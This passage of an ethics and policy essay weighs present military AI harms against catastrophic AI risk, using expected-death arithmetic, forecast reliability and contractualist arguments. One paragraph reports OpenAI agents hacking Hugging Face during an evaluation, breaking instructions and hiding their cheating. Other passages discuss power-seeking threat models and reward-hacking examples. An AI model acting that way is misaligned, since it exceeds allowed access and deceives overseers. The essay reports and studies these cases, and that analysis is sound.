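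Even if each of those existential articles had replaced an article about an existing harm, the loss would have been modest. But the figures end long before September 2026, and a short item on an inside page counts the same as a front-page story. General data on AI coverage like these also help little with the question of war, because none of the six categories that Allaham and colleagues report is for military uses. War appears partly in the existential category, which includes fears that people will lose control of AI, leading to war or the use of nuclear weapons.

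Research papers offer the clearest sign of a shift. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety, which Silva defines narrowly as work on misaligned, misused or uncontrollable systems, rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

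Silva sees this as part of a political shift away from harms that people suffer now. The share of ethics papers also rose, from about 5% to 6%, so the totals don't show that safety grew at the expense of ethics. Both fields grew relative to the rest of AI research. At the large technical conferences, though, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%, so safety may have displaced some of them there.

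An increase in safety papers also doesn't mean an increase in papers about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers across all six years, only 28 dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. Most of the others were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to individuals or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva's main concern is racism, and none of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

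AI safety and AI ethics researchers seem to have little contact with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found 83.1% homophily, a measure of how much researchers' links stay within their own field. If few researchers work in both fields, safety probably didn't grow mainly by drawing people away from ethics. The fields can still compete for grants and for places at the same conferences.

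The best support for an institutional version of the claim comes from the frameworks AI companies write for themselves, which set out which dangerous abilities in a model would require the company to add safeguards or stop. According to Silva, these frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Of the frameworks in the report Silva relies on, only Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination. Fear of catastrophe clearly shaped the frameworks. But companies may handle discrimination under other policies, and the frameworks alone don't show whether companies would have done more about it without that fear.

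### War gets little attention from either side

Silva sorted the ethics and safety papers into 39 topics, none of which is war. The closest topic, surveillance and policing, accounts for 27 of the 4,226 ethics papers. Researchers who study present harms have therefore paid little attention to AI-enabled violence either, as Current Affairs complained. If all the safety researchers had worked on ethics instead, most would presumably have written about fairness and privacy, like their colleagues.

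The law has a similar gap. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act exempted systems for purely military purposes in 2021, two years before the open letters on extinction, and the final act kept a military exemption. Governments like to keep control of their own armies, so they had a reason to exempt military systems without any fear of superintelligence. A critic who blames AI-risk essays for the neglect of Lavender's victims has to show that people would otherwise have paid attention to those victims, and the record before 2023 suggests that few would have.

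### A test using September 2026

The warnings by Coxon and Hubinger allow a better test because they came suddenly and reached a huge audience. Researchers could count articles about military AI in the months before and after 8 September 2026, taking most of them from GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has already used GDELT to compare coverage in six countries, including the United States and Israel, whose armies used Maven and Lavender. Researchers would need to add a category for systems armies already use, separate from stories about future robot wars, and check a sample of the articles by hand.

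Simply comparing coverage before and after would be misleading, because other events also put military AI in the news that autumn. Bloomberg published new reports on Minab and Maven, a UN committee voted on autonomous weapons in October, and governments met in Geneva in November. Coverage probably rose for those reasons alone.

Researchers could address this by comparing outlets that gave the warnings a lot of space with outlets that gave them little. Suppose the first group went from 10 articles a week on military AI to 14, and the second from 10 to 18. Coverage rose in both, but the warnings may have reduced the first group's coverage by four articles a week. This inference holds only if coverage in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which the researchers could partly check by seeing whether it had moved together during the summer. They could also follow Eisensee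 and Strömberg and compare days when the warnings led the news with days when a hurricane or a big trial happened to displace them.

To test the third premise, the researchers would also have to count what people did. They could record how often members of Congress asked about the unpublished Minab inquiry, how many hearings dealt with AI in targeting, and how much foundations gave to groups that document air strikes. Grants take months to approve, so this part would need at least a year.

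The critics would be right if coverage of military AI grew least, or fell, where the warnings got the most space, and if action weakened too. If coverage grew most there, the warnings would have brought attention to present victims. It is also quite plausible that the warnings made no difference to coverage, given how little attention the people on Lavender's list had received before September.

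## Comparing a present harm with a possible one by expected deaths

Even if warnings of catastrophe take nothing away from present victims, a foundation or government department still has to divide a limited budget. One method is to estimate how many deaths each use of the money would prevent and fund whichever would prevent more. This puts a certain harm and one that may never happen on the same scale. The arithmetic is easy, but some of the inputs are close to guesses.

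### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

People often describe the choice as one between near-term and long-term harms. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers use these terms for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how large they are. Some writers mix these meanings in a single definition. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by the AI's abilities, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

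Several cases in this dispute fit neither label well. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo came from an ordinary chatbot, but the war it might have started was uncertain and could have been enormous. Hubinger's worry is "long-term" by Brundage's definition because nobody has built the AI he fears, yet he thinks it could kill everyone before today's toddlers finish school. Prunkl and Whittlestone also warn that using only two categories hides whatever falls between them, such as the lasting effects of existing AI. For instance, if officers get used to approving a target in 20 seconds, armies may keep the habit for decades.

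The labels also lead people to misidentify what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* popularized the worry that AI could cause human extinction, with a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men disagreed about how important it is to work on the danger now, and how much such work could achieve. Andrew Ng, also a prominent computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how anyone could "productively worry" about that before people had set foot there. A person could think extinction quite likely and still agree with Ng that nobody can do much about it yet.

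### The calculation, with an invented example

A comparison by expected deaths keeps these matters apart:

> deaths averted = deaths at stake × probability × share of the risk that the work removes

Multiplying the first two terms gives the *expected deaths* from a harm if nobody does anything more about it. The probability is 1 for a harm that is already happening. The last term measures what extra effort would achieve beyond what others already do, and it doesn't depend on the size of the problem. It may be close to zero for an enormous danger if nobody knows what would help, while a smaller danger may have a cheap remedy that nobody has paid for. A recent photograph of the Minab school, for example, would have cost very little. Coxon's claim that AI development is the most dangerous human activity concerns only the first two terms.

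Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two hypothetical programmes. Programme A would prevent 5% of the deaths from a harm that kills 10,000 people a year, saving 5,000 people over ten years. Programme B would cut from 1% to 0.999% the chance that a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people within the same ten years, saving 80,000 people in expectation.

| Programme | Deaths at stake | Probability | Share removed | Deaths averted |
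|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1 | 5% | 5,000 |
| B | 8 billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 |
| B, if catastrophe is less likely | 8 billion | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 |
| B, if the work achieves less | 8 billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 |

The two programmes prevent the same number of expected deaths when the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the share of the risk B removes equals 5,000 divided by 8 billion, or 0.000000625. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, B has to remove one part in 16,000 of the risk to match A. If it is 10%, one part in 160,000 is enough. Multiplying the probability by ten helps B as much as multiplying the share it removes by ten, but the public argument is almost entirely about the probability.

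The figure of 80,000 is an average over all possible outcomes. B makes no difference in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 and saves everybody in the remaining one. If the ten years pass without a catastrophe, which was 99% likely anyway, B's staff can't tell whether they helped. A's staff can check the number of deaths each year and change their methods if it isn't falling.

Real work against present harms is less certain to save lives than Programme A. Although the deaths are certain, a campaign may prevent none of them, as campaigners for a treaty found in Geneva. A campaign with a one-in-fifty chance of halving A's harm for ten years would save 1,000 people in expectation, not many more than B saves when the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%. The last term can also be negative. A company might trust a safety technique enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back, and officers might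 trust target lists too much once a new check is added.

### How well anyone can know the probability

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is his personal view and not Anthropic's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out. In the same post, which CBS News quotes, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 10% rather than 2% or 40%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes Hinton's second remark as the sounder one. (*P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe.)

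Other estimates vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers in which a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that work well for world politics, spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports the results. Harford also reports figures from AIRO, a project that uses AI systems as forecasters.

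| Who gave the estimate | What AI would do | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Kill all humans | 2036 | More than 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | Cause human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | Cause human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI systems in AIRO | Kill about a billion people | 2050 | Less than 5% |

Hubinger and AIRO contradict each other. Nobody can consistently give a catastrophe that kills everyone by 2036 a chance above 10% and one that kills a billion people by 2050 a chance below 5%, because the first would also count as the second.

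These disagreements are large enough to change which programme saves more people in the example. If we spread the superforecasters' 0.38% evenly over the 78 years it covers, the chance for one decade is about 0.05%, and Programme B saves about 3,900 people, fewer than A. With the AI experts' median, B would save about 31,000, and with Hubinger's figure, at least 800,000. An even spread is crude, since most people who fear AI think the danger will grow, but it shows that serious estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

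Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. An insurer can work out the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of machines wiping out the species that built them. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as substitutes, but neither is much help in predicting whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids without a past extinction because they have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur. They can also calculate roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and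 Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that her estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good except that she never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million predictions to show that she was worse using one common way of scoring forecasts, and about a trillion using another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to join the field and then hear the same opinion from their colleagues.

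The thought experiment applies to very small risks. It shows that we can't tell from a track record whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. It is much less damaging to a figure like Hubinger's, because ordinary scoring can detect a forecaster who often says 10% when the truth is 1%. His figure is hard to check because we lack similar events to score. Unreliable estimates can also be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict other people's freedom have to justify their estimates, because a democratic government should not impose burdensome rules for reasons that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is about governments, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, such as a foundation choosing between A and B.

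*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the version of the essay republished in AI as Normal Technology in 2026, says that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the earlier ones. A later essay there by the same writers accepts expected-death calculations for pandemics and criticises governments for ignoring them. A 2019 report had warned of a germ that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Pandemics have happened often enough to give such an estimate some basis. The writers regard AI mainly as something that makes such familiar dangers worse, and they reject expected-death calculations for extinction by AI.

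It is also unclear what assumptions the probability rests on. One reader of the original essay pointed out that we can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth as if nobody would try to deflect it. AI has no obvious "do nothing" case, because it exists only if people build it, and companies make it controllable partly because customers want products that obey. A reader of Hanania similarly suspected that some optimistic forecasters already assume governments will curb the technology. If so, their forecasts don't support the argument that governments needn't act.

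Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* draws the old distinction between risk, where we can estimate the odds from past cases, and uncertainty, where we have no past cases. A percentage is still acceptable under uncertainty if everyone understands it as a degree of confidence. But people don't always interpret these percentages the same way. Lina Khan, for example, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%.

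### Catastrophes short of extinction

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, recommends examining each route to disaster instead of exchanging probability estimates. Its writers have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental collapse, and say they have no special knowledge of AI. Their main example is a 2025 study in which Rand researchers ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, although there are enough to kill hundreds of millions or even billions. The researchers did think an AI might secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The essay's writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

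The essay concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI's safety. The formula partly supports this, because if we count only people alive today, a disaster that kills 1 billion matters as much as one that kills 8 billion but is one-eighth as likely. Smaller disasters are also easier to study, since they would mostly involve weapons, germs and computer networks that experts already understand. Similarly, AIRO forecasts losses starting at a thousand lives because people will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and the results may reveal something about the larger ones. But choosing a more practical standard doesn't make extinction less likely, and someone who thinks it has a 10% chance would still have to count it.

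Even a perfect forecast would leave out the last term. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want in the 1980s and 1990s, but didn't ask whether people would want it in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a foundation that knew the exact probability of extinction still wouldn't know what to fund.

### Whether an AI would want that much power

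Because the numbers have so little behind them, much depends on the arguments for expecting a catastrophe at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the most important, in a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It makes six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
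3. It will be much harder to build agents that are aligned than agents that only look good enough to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. They will end up disempowering all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each claim conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities can be multiplied. In an invented example, if each claim had a probability of 80%, the conclusion would have a probability of about 26%. If the probability of just one claim fell to 8%, that of the conclusion would fall to about 2.6%.

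Thorstad's doubts are mostly about the third and fourth claims. People usually defend them with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad grants that power is useful but doesn't think it follows that an agent would do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if an AI would want power so much, and care so little about people, that it would permanently disempower humanity.

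Those who expect this often point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to experiment on them. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

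That test is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer and then act differently. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Models of that kind can presumably explain why hacking is wrong, yet according to Breakthrough Journal, these agents violated instructions and hid their cheating. But hacking a company to do well in an evaluation falls far short of overthrowing humanity, so Thorstad is right that examples like these don't establish the larger claim.

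Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a simplified model, an agent can best serve most of its possible goals by keeping its options open, and an agent that is switched off has no options left. Thorstad imagines that designers add a "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, entering it would best serve most possible goals. Unless adding these states would make AI safe, then, counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. He makes the same point about people. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of ranking those four acts put a crime first, but it isn't just luck that a decent person helps her.

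If Thorstad is right, estimates of the probability of catastrophe should be lower, which he notes would make work on poverty, health or climate change relatively more attractive. He doesn't offer a lower figure, though, and the probability could be high even if the arguments he criticizes are bad. His criticism is also limited to AI systems that seek power for themselves. It doesn't address Amodei's fear that a person could use AI to make a biological weapon, which would require only a system that followed instructions.

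### Price's case for a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that people who ask for better probabilities before acting misunderstand how to handle danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. His principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

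Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned about the seals months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The engineers were much closer, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a very rough upper limit of 1 in 10 million, about the rate of serious accidents per airline flight.

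Price also answers the objection that the figures for AI are guesses. Experts had to judge the Challenger's seals without large statistical trials too, and he thinks AI differs only in degree. A decision-maker has to work with rough and disputed numbers whenever doing nothing is also a choice. If the foundation in the example funds A because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, it is acting as though B fell below the point where the two tie.

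The comparison with Challenger makes the case for AI risk look somewhat stronger than it is. The engineers knew about the part that failed and the temperature on the day, as Price acknowledges, whereas nobody has seen the machine that worries Hubinger. A delay of a few days would also have been a minor setback for NASA. More importantly, a danger can meet Price's standard for being taken seriously without deserving more money than a present harm. Price doesn't claim otherwise. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and would like the same researchers to study them together.

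Price and Narayanan disagree about who has to prove what, and an illustration Price borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas helps explain why. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind policies such as restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Like a wrongful conviction, these restrictions would burden people who have done nothing wrong. Paying researchers to study a danger is closer to examining a patient, so a small probability of harm can justify the research without justifying the restrictions.

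Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would do good even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They go too far when they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As a reader commented under their essay, people who think nobody can estimate this risk should not be so sure which policies would raise it.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Comparing harms by expected deaths can give a minute chance of an enormous disaster more weight than a larger chance of a smaller one. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God however unlikely they think it is that he exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In a modern variant called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise use magic powers to kill a trillion people somewhere. You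 think the chance that he is telling the truth is absurdly small, but if it is more than about one in a trillion, handing over the wallet saves at least one life in expectation. If you still refuse, he can name a larger number, so anyone who decides only by multiplying probability by deaths will end up obeying whoever makes the most extreme claim.

Narayanan and Kapoor see this danger in the AI debate. They write that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss because it prevents all future lives, preventing it should be everyone's top priority all the time. The example limits this problem by counting only living people. A catastrophe can kill at most 8 billion of them, so A prevents more expected deaths whenever the probability multiplied by the share removed is below 0.000000625. Longtermists, who also count people not yet born, remove that limit. If there would be a million future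 people for each person alive now, the programmes tie at a figure a million times smaller, and almost no amount of doubt about B's chances would make A the better choice.

One remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men disregard. But small risks add up. A single car journey is far less likely than that to kill anybody, yet a country that ignored the danger of every journey would have no seat belts and thousands of extra deaths a year.

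The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that rejecting tiny probabilities also has another odd result. Suppose you can save one person for certain, or ten people with a 99% chance. Most people would choose the ten. Suppose each further offer multiplies the number of lives by ten and makes success only 1% less likely than in the offer before. Every step looks reasonable, but after about 1,375 of them you have given up a certain rescue for a one-in-a-million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. To avoid that, you must either refuse a trade that looks just as good as the ones you accepted, or give up the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Nobody has found a comfortable solution. With only 8 billion people to save, however, the offers stop after nine steps, when the chance of success is still about 91%.

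Price replies that the problem is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". That description fits the 10% or 3% chance of a catastrophe, but not the chance that one programme prevents it. Programme B has a one-in-100,000 chance of making any difference when it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and only a one-in-1.6-million chance when it ties with Programme A.

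Yet B's chance, unlike the mugger's, is small because the work is one small part of a large job, provided that the 1% and the thousandth rest on more than a guess. If a thousand programmes each removed a different thousandth of the risk, together they would remove all of it, and someone who rejected each one as too unlikely to matter would leave the 1% chance of extinction in place. Giving the mugger a thousand people's wallets would not add up in this way. Much work against present harms does. One letter to Congress about the Minab inquiry will almost certainly change nothing, but if enough people sent one, Congress might press the Pentagon to publish.

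## Whether people already being harmed have the stronger claim

In the invented example, Programme B prevents 80,000 expected deaths from a possible catastrophe, and Programme A prevents 5,000 from a harm that is already killing people. Someone can accept both figures and still think the foundation should choose A. A mother who pays for her sick daughter's operation doesn't first check whether the money would save more strangers elsewhere, and few people think she should. So one person's claim to be helped can sometimes outweigh a larger number of lives. It is harder to show that the victims of existing harms have such a claim on strangers.

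### Victims whom we can identify

*Identified victims* are specific people known to be harmed. *Statistical victims* are an unknown few among many who each bear a small risk. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the death of a particular person arouses feelings that mostly disappear when the death is statistical. When a toddler known as Baby Jessica was trapped in a well in Texas, people sent her family more than $700,000. According to *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003), that money could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

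Baby Jessica had a face and a story, so her case doesn't show whether identification matters by itself. Small and Loewenstein tested identification without those details in a laboratory game with 76 students. Each student received $10, and some then lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could give part of it to one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number, and neither ever learned who the other was. Students who drew that number just before choosing how much to give gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it just afterwards gave $2.12.

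The second experiment used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for poor families. In Pittsburgh, 234 people who had just earned $5 for a survey read a letter asking them to give some of it. People whose letter said the charity had already chosen a family from a list of four, without saying which, gave $2.93 on average, compared with $2.33 for those whose letter said it would choose one later. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

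The order of a draw doesn't seem to affect what anybody deserves, yet changing it raised gifts in the game by about 60%, which is a reason to distrust the feeling. But correcting the feeling can also do harm. In the field experiments in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people who learned about the bias gave less to identified victims and no more to statistical ones. A campaigner who scolds readers for caring more about one girl in Minab than about billions of possible victims might therefore reduce the help the girl's family gets without helping the billions.

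A bias in our feelings could still point to a real reason. Philosophers discuss this in *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal. *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022) retells a case from Daniels's chapter. A doctor has five doses of a medicine. Bernard is ill and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Many people want to save Bernard because each of the others faces only a one-in-five risk. The objection is that one person will die either way. The woman who will die if Bernard gets the medicine has as much to lose as he does, though nobody knows yet who she is.

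The objection seems right, at least about identification, because learning someone's name doesn't change what is at stake for her. If Bernard has a stronger claim, it must be because his risk is much greater.

Even if identification did count, it would strengthen present victims' claim less than critics of AI-risk essays might hope. We can identify the girls who died at Minab, but nobody can save them. A better rule for checking targets would save people from strikes that no one has planned yet, and those people are statistical victims, like the 5,000 whom Programme A would save. Identification could strengthen the case for helping the wounded, the bereaved and anyone already on a target list. But it wouldn't weaken the case for preventing extinction in the way it usually weakens the case for prevention, since extinction would kill everyone we know and not just an unknown few.

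### Comparing claims one person at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed *contractualism* in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so they can't pool their objections. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of a choice between curing Ann's terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann even if a billion people got headaches, because each of them could object only to their own headache. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, so they would let Ann die if that prevented enough headaches.

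Most real choices involve risk, and contractualists disagree about how to weigh objections to it. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposes judging a choice by each person's prospects before anyone acts (*ex ante*), discounting a harm by the chance that it won't happen to that person. Rüger illustrates this with one of Frick's cases. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick chooses the second because it gives every child better prospects, even though about 1,000 children will die if everyone receives it. Scanlon originally judged such choices by their outcomes (*ex post*), which rules out the second vaccine because a child who dies has a stronger objection than one who loses the use of a leg.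 He later changed his mind and credited Frick.

To apply Frick's view to the foundation's choice, suppose that 2 million people are exposed to the harm that Programme A reduces.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose risk falls | 2 million | 8 billion |
| Fall in each person's risk of death | 0.25 percentage points (1 in 400) | 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) |
| Expected deaths averted | 5,000 | 80,000 |

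Each of the 2 million people has a claim to Programme A that is 250 times as strong as anyone's claim to Programme B. Frick's view therefore favours A, although B saves 16 times as many lives in expectation.

But A wins because its benefits are concentrated, which has little to do with whether the harm already exists. If a billion people shared the risk that A reduces, each would gain only 0.0005 points and B would win on both measures. B would also win if it cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, since everybody would gain a full point. Air strikes on a small territory usually put a limited number of people in serious danger, so this view gives their victims a strong claim, but it may not do the same for victims of a harm spread thinly across a whole country.

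One objection is that Frick neglects numbers. He imagines a miner, Jones, who will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. For the same money, we could make the mine safer and cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives in expectation. Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives in expectation, and Frick admits that here his view "goes too far". He lets other considerations, such as the much greater loss of life, override it at some point, which might be above or below 20 deaths. Programme B saves 16 people for each one A saves, so a follower of Frick can't be at all sure that A should take priority. Rüger complains that if contractualists appeal to total well-being whenever their theory gives an unwelcome answer, the theory itself contributes little.

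Rüger also objects to the importance that Frick gives to ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots and kills the hostage in the only box made of ordinary glass, or shoots at the other 25 boxes and leaves the people inside with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would save her. If the boxes are opaque, letting the villain kill gives each hostage a 1-in-26 chance of dying, and on Rüger's figures this makes every hostage's prospects slightly better than the alternative does. On Frick's view, you would then sacrifice Zeta only because nobody knows which box she is in.

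That would be alarming in war, because an officer who never found out who was in a building could treat each resident as having a claim only against a small risk. Frick partly answers this by defending acting in ignorance when it would be very expensive to find out more, but at Minab an internet search might have been enough.

### When everyone dies or no one does

Curran (2025) argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that returning to Scanlon's original approach and looking at outcomes would not help a supporter of Programme B when the harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation.

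If each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, about 50 more of them would die without the research. Arthur could tell the ten patients that he was leaving them to die to save 50 others. But the AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so no possible outcome has 50 deaths. The research has a one in 2 million chance of making a difference, so if Arthur funds it, he will almost certainly let ten people die and save nobody. Curran therefore thinks that people who refuse to add up separate claims should choose the patients, whichever way they look at risk.

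Many philosophers take a middle position, in which smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it. They would save ten people from paralysis in all four limbs rather than one person from death, but they wouldn't let anyone die to prevent headaches. On Curran's test, a smaller claim is serious enough if you could permissibly refuse to bear that harm yourself to spare someone else the larger one. If a child is choking across a slightly dangerous road, you must cross despite the tiny chance that a car will kill you, so tiny risks of death don't count against a near-certain one.

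This helps Arthur's patients more than it helps the people in Programme A, none of whom faces near-certain death. For them the test is whether you may refuse a 1-in-100,000 risk of death when accepting it would spare a stranger a 1-in-400 risk. People would probably disagree about that. If you may refuse, the 8 billion small claims count and together outweigh the 2 million larger ones, so B should take priority.

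Curran anticipates the reply that Arthur's catastrophe was very unlikely from the start, whereas the catastrophes that worry longtermists may not be. She answers that the claims are weak because the research achieves so little for each person, which can be true even when the danger is great. But she doesn't conclude that everyone should stop working on catastrophes. She thinks a plausible moral theory would at least permit such work and would forbid letting a man die to spare a trainload of passengers a delay, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

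Others think we should add up different people's claims. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that separate people each have independent value, so it is five times worse for five people to be tortured to death than for one. Contractualists can accept much of this, since Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong claims. The two sides disagree about unequal claims, where the most defensible position seems to be that a person's need can give her claim extra weight, but not so much that numbers stop mattering. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly argues that Frick's kind of contractualism identifies something important about the ethics of risk but can't supply all of it.

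### Duties that come from taking part

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished the duty to do good from the duties not to injure people and to make amends for a wrong. A driver who has knocked down a cyclist must stop and call an ambulance, even if she could save more lives by driving on, working an extra hour and giving her wages to charity.

A government or company that takes part in wrongful killing is in the driver's position. It must stop, and it owes the survivors repair, such as the truth about what happened, medical care and money. It doesn't owe repair to the possible victims of somebody else's AI. So present victims have a stronger claim on those responsible for their injuries, however many deaths are expected elsewhere.

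Suppliers may reply that their software made no difference, and the Minab strike might well have happened without AI. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) gives a reason not to accept this as a full excuse. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. Removing any one airman would have barely changed the death toll, so if only those who made a difference were accountable, hardly anyone would be. Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint act share accountability for it. His argument applies to a company that knowingly supplies targeting software, but not to one whose public chatbot an officer used without its knowledge. Palantir and Anthropic both knowingly supplied the armed forces, but how much either owes over Minab depends partly on facts that remain secret.

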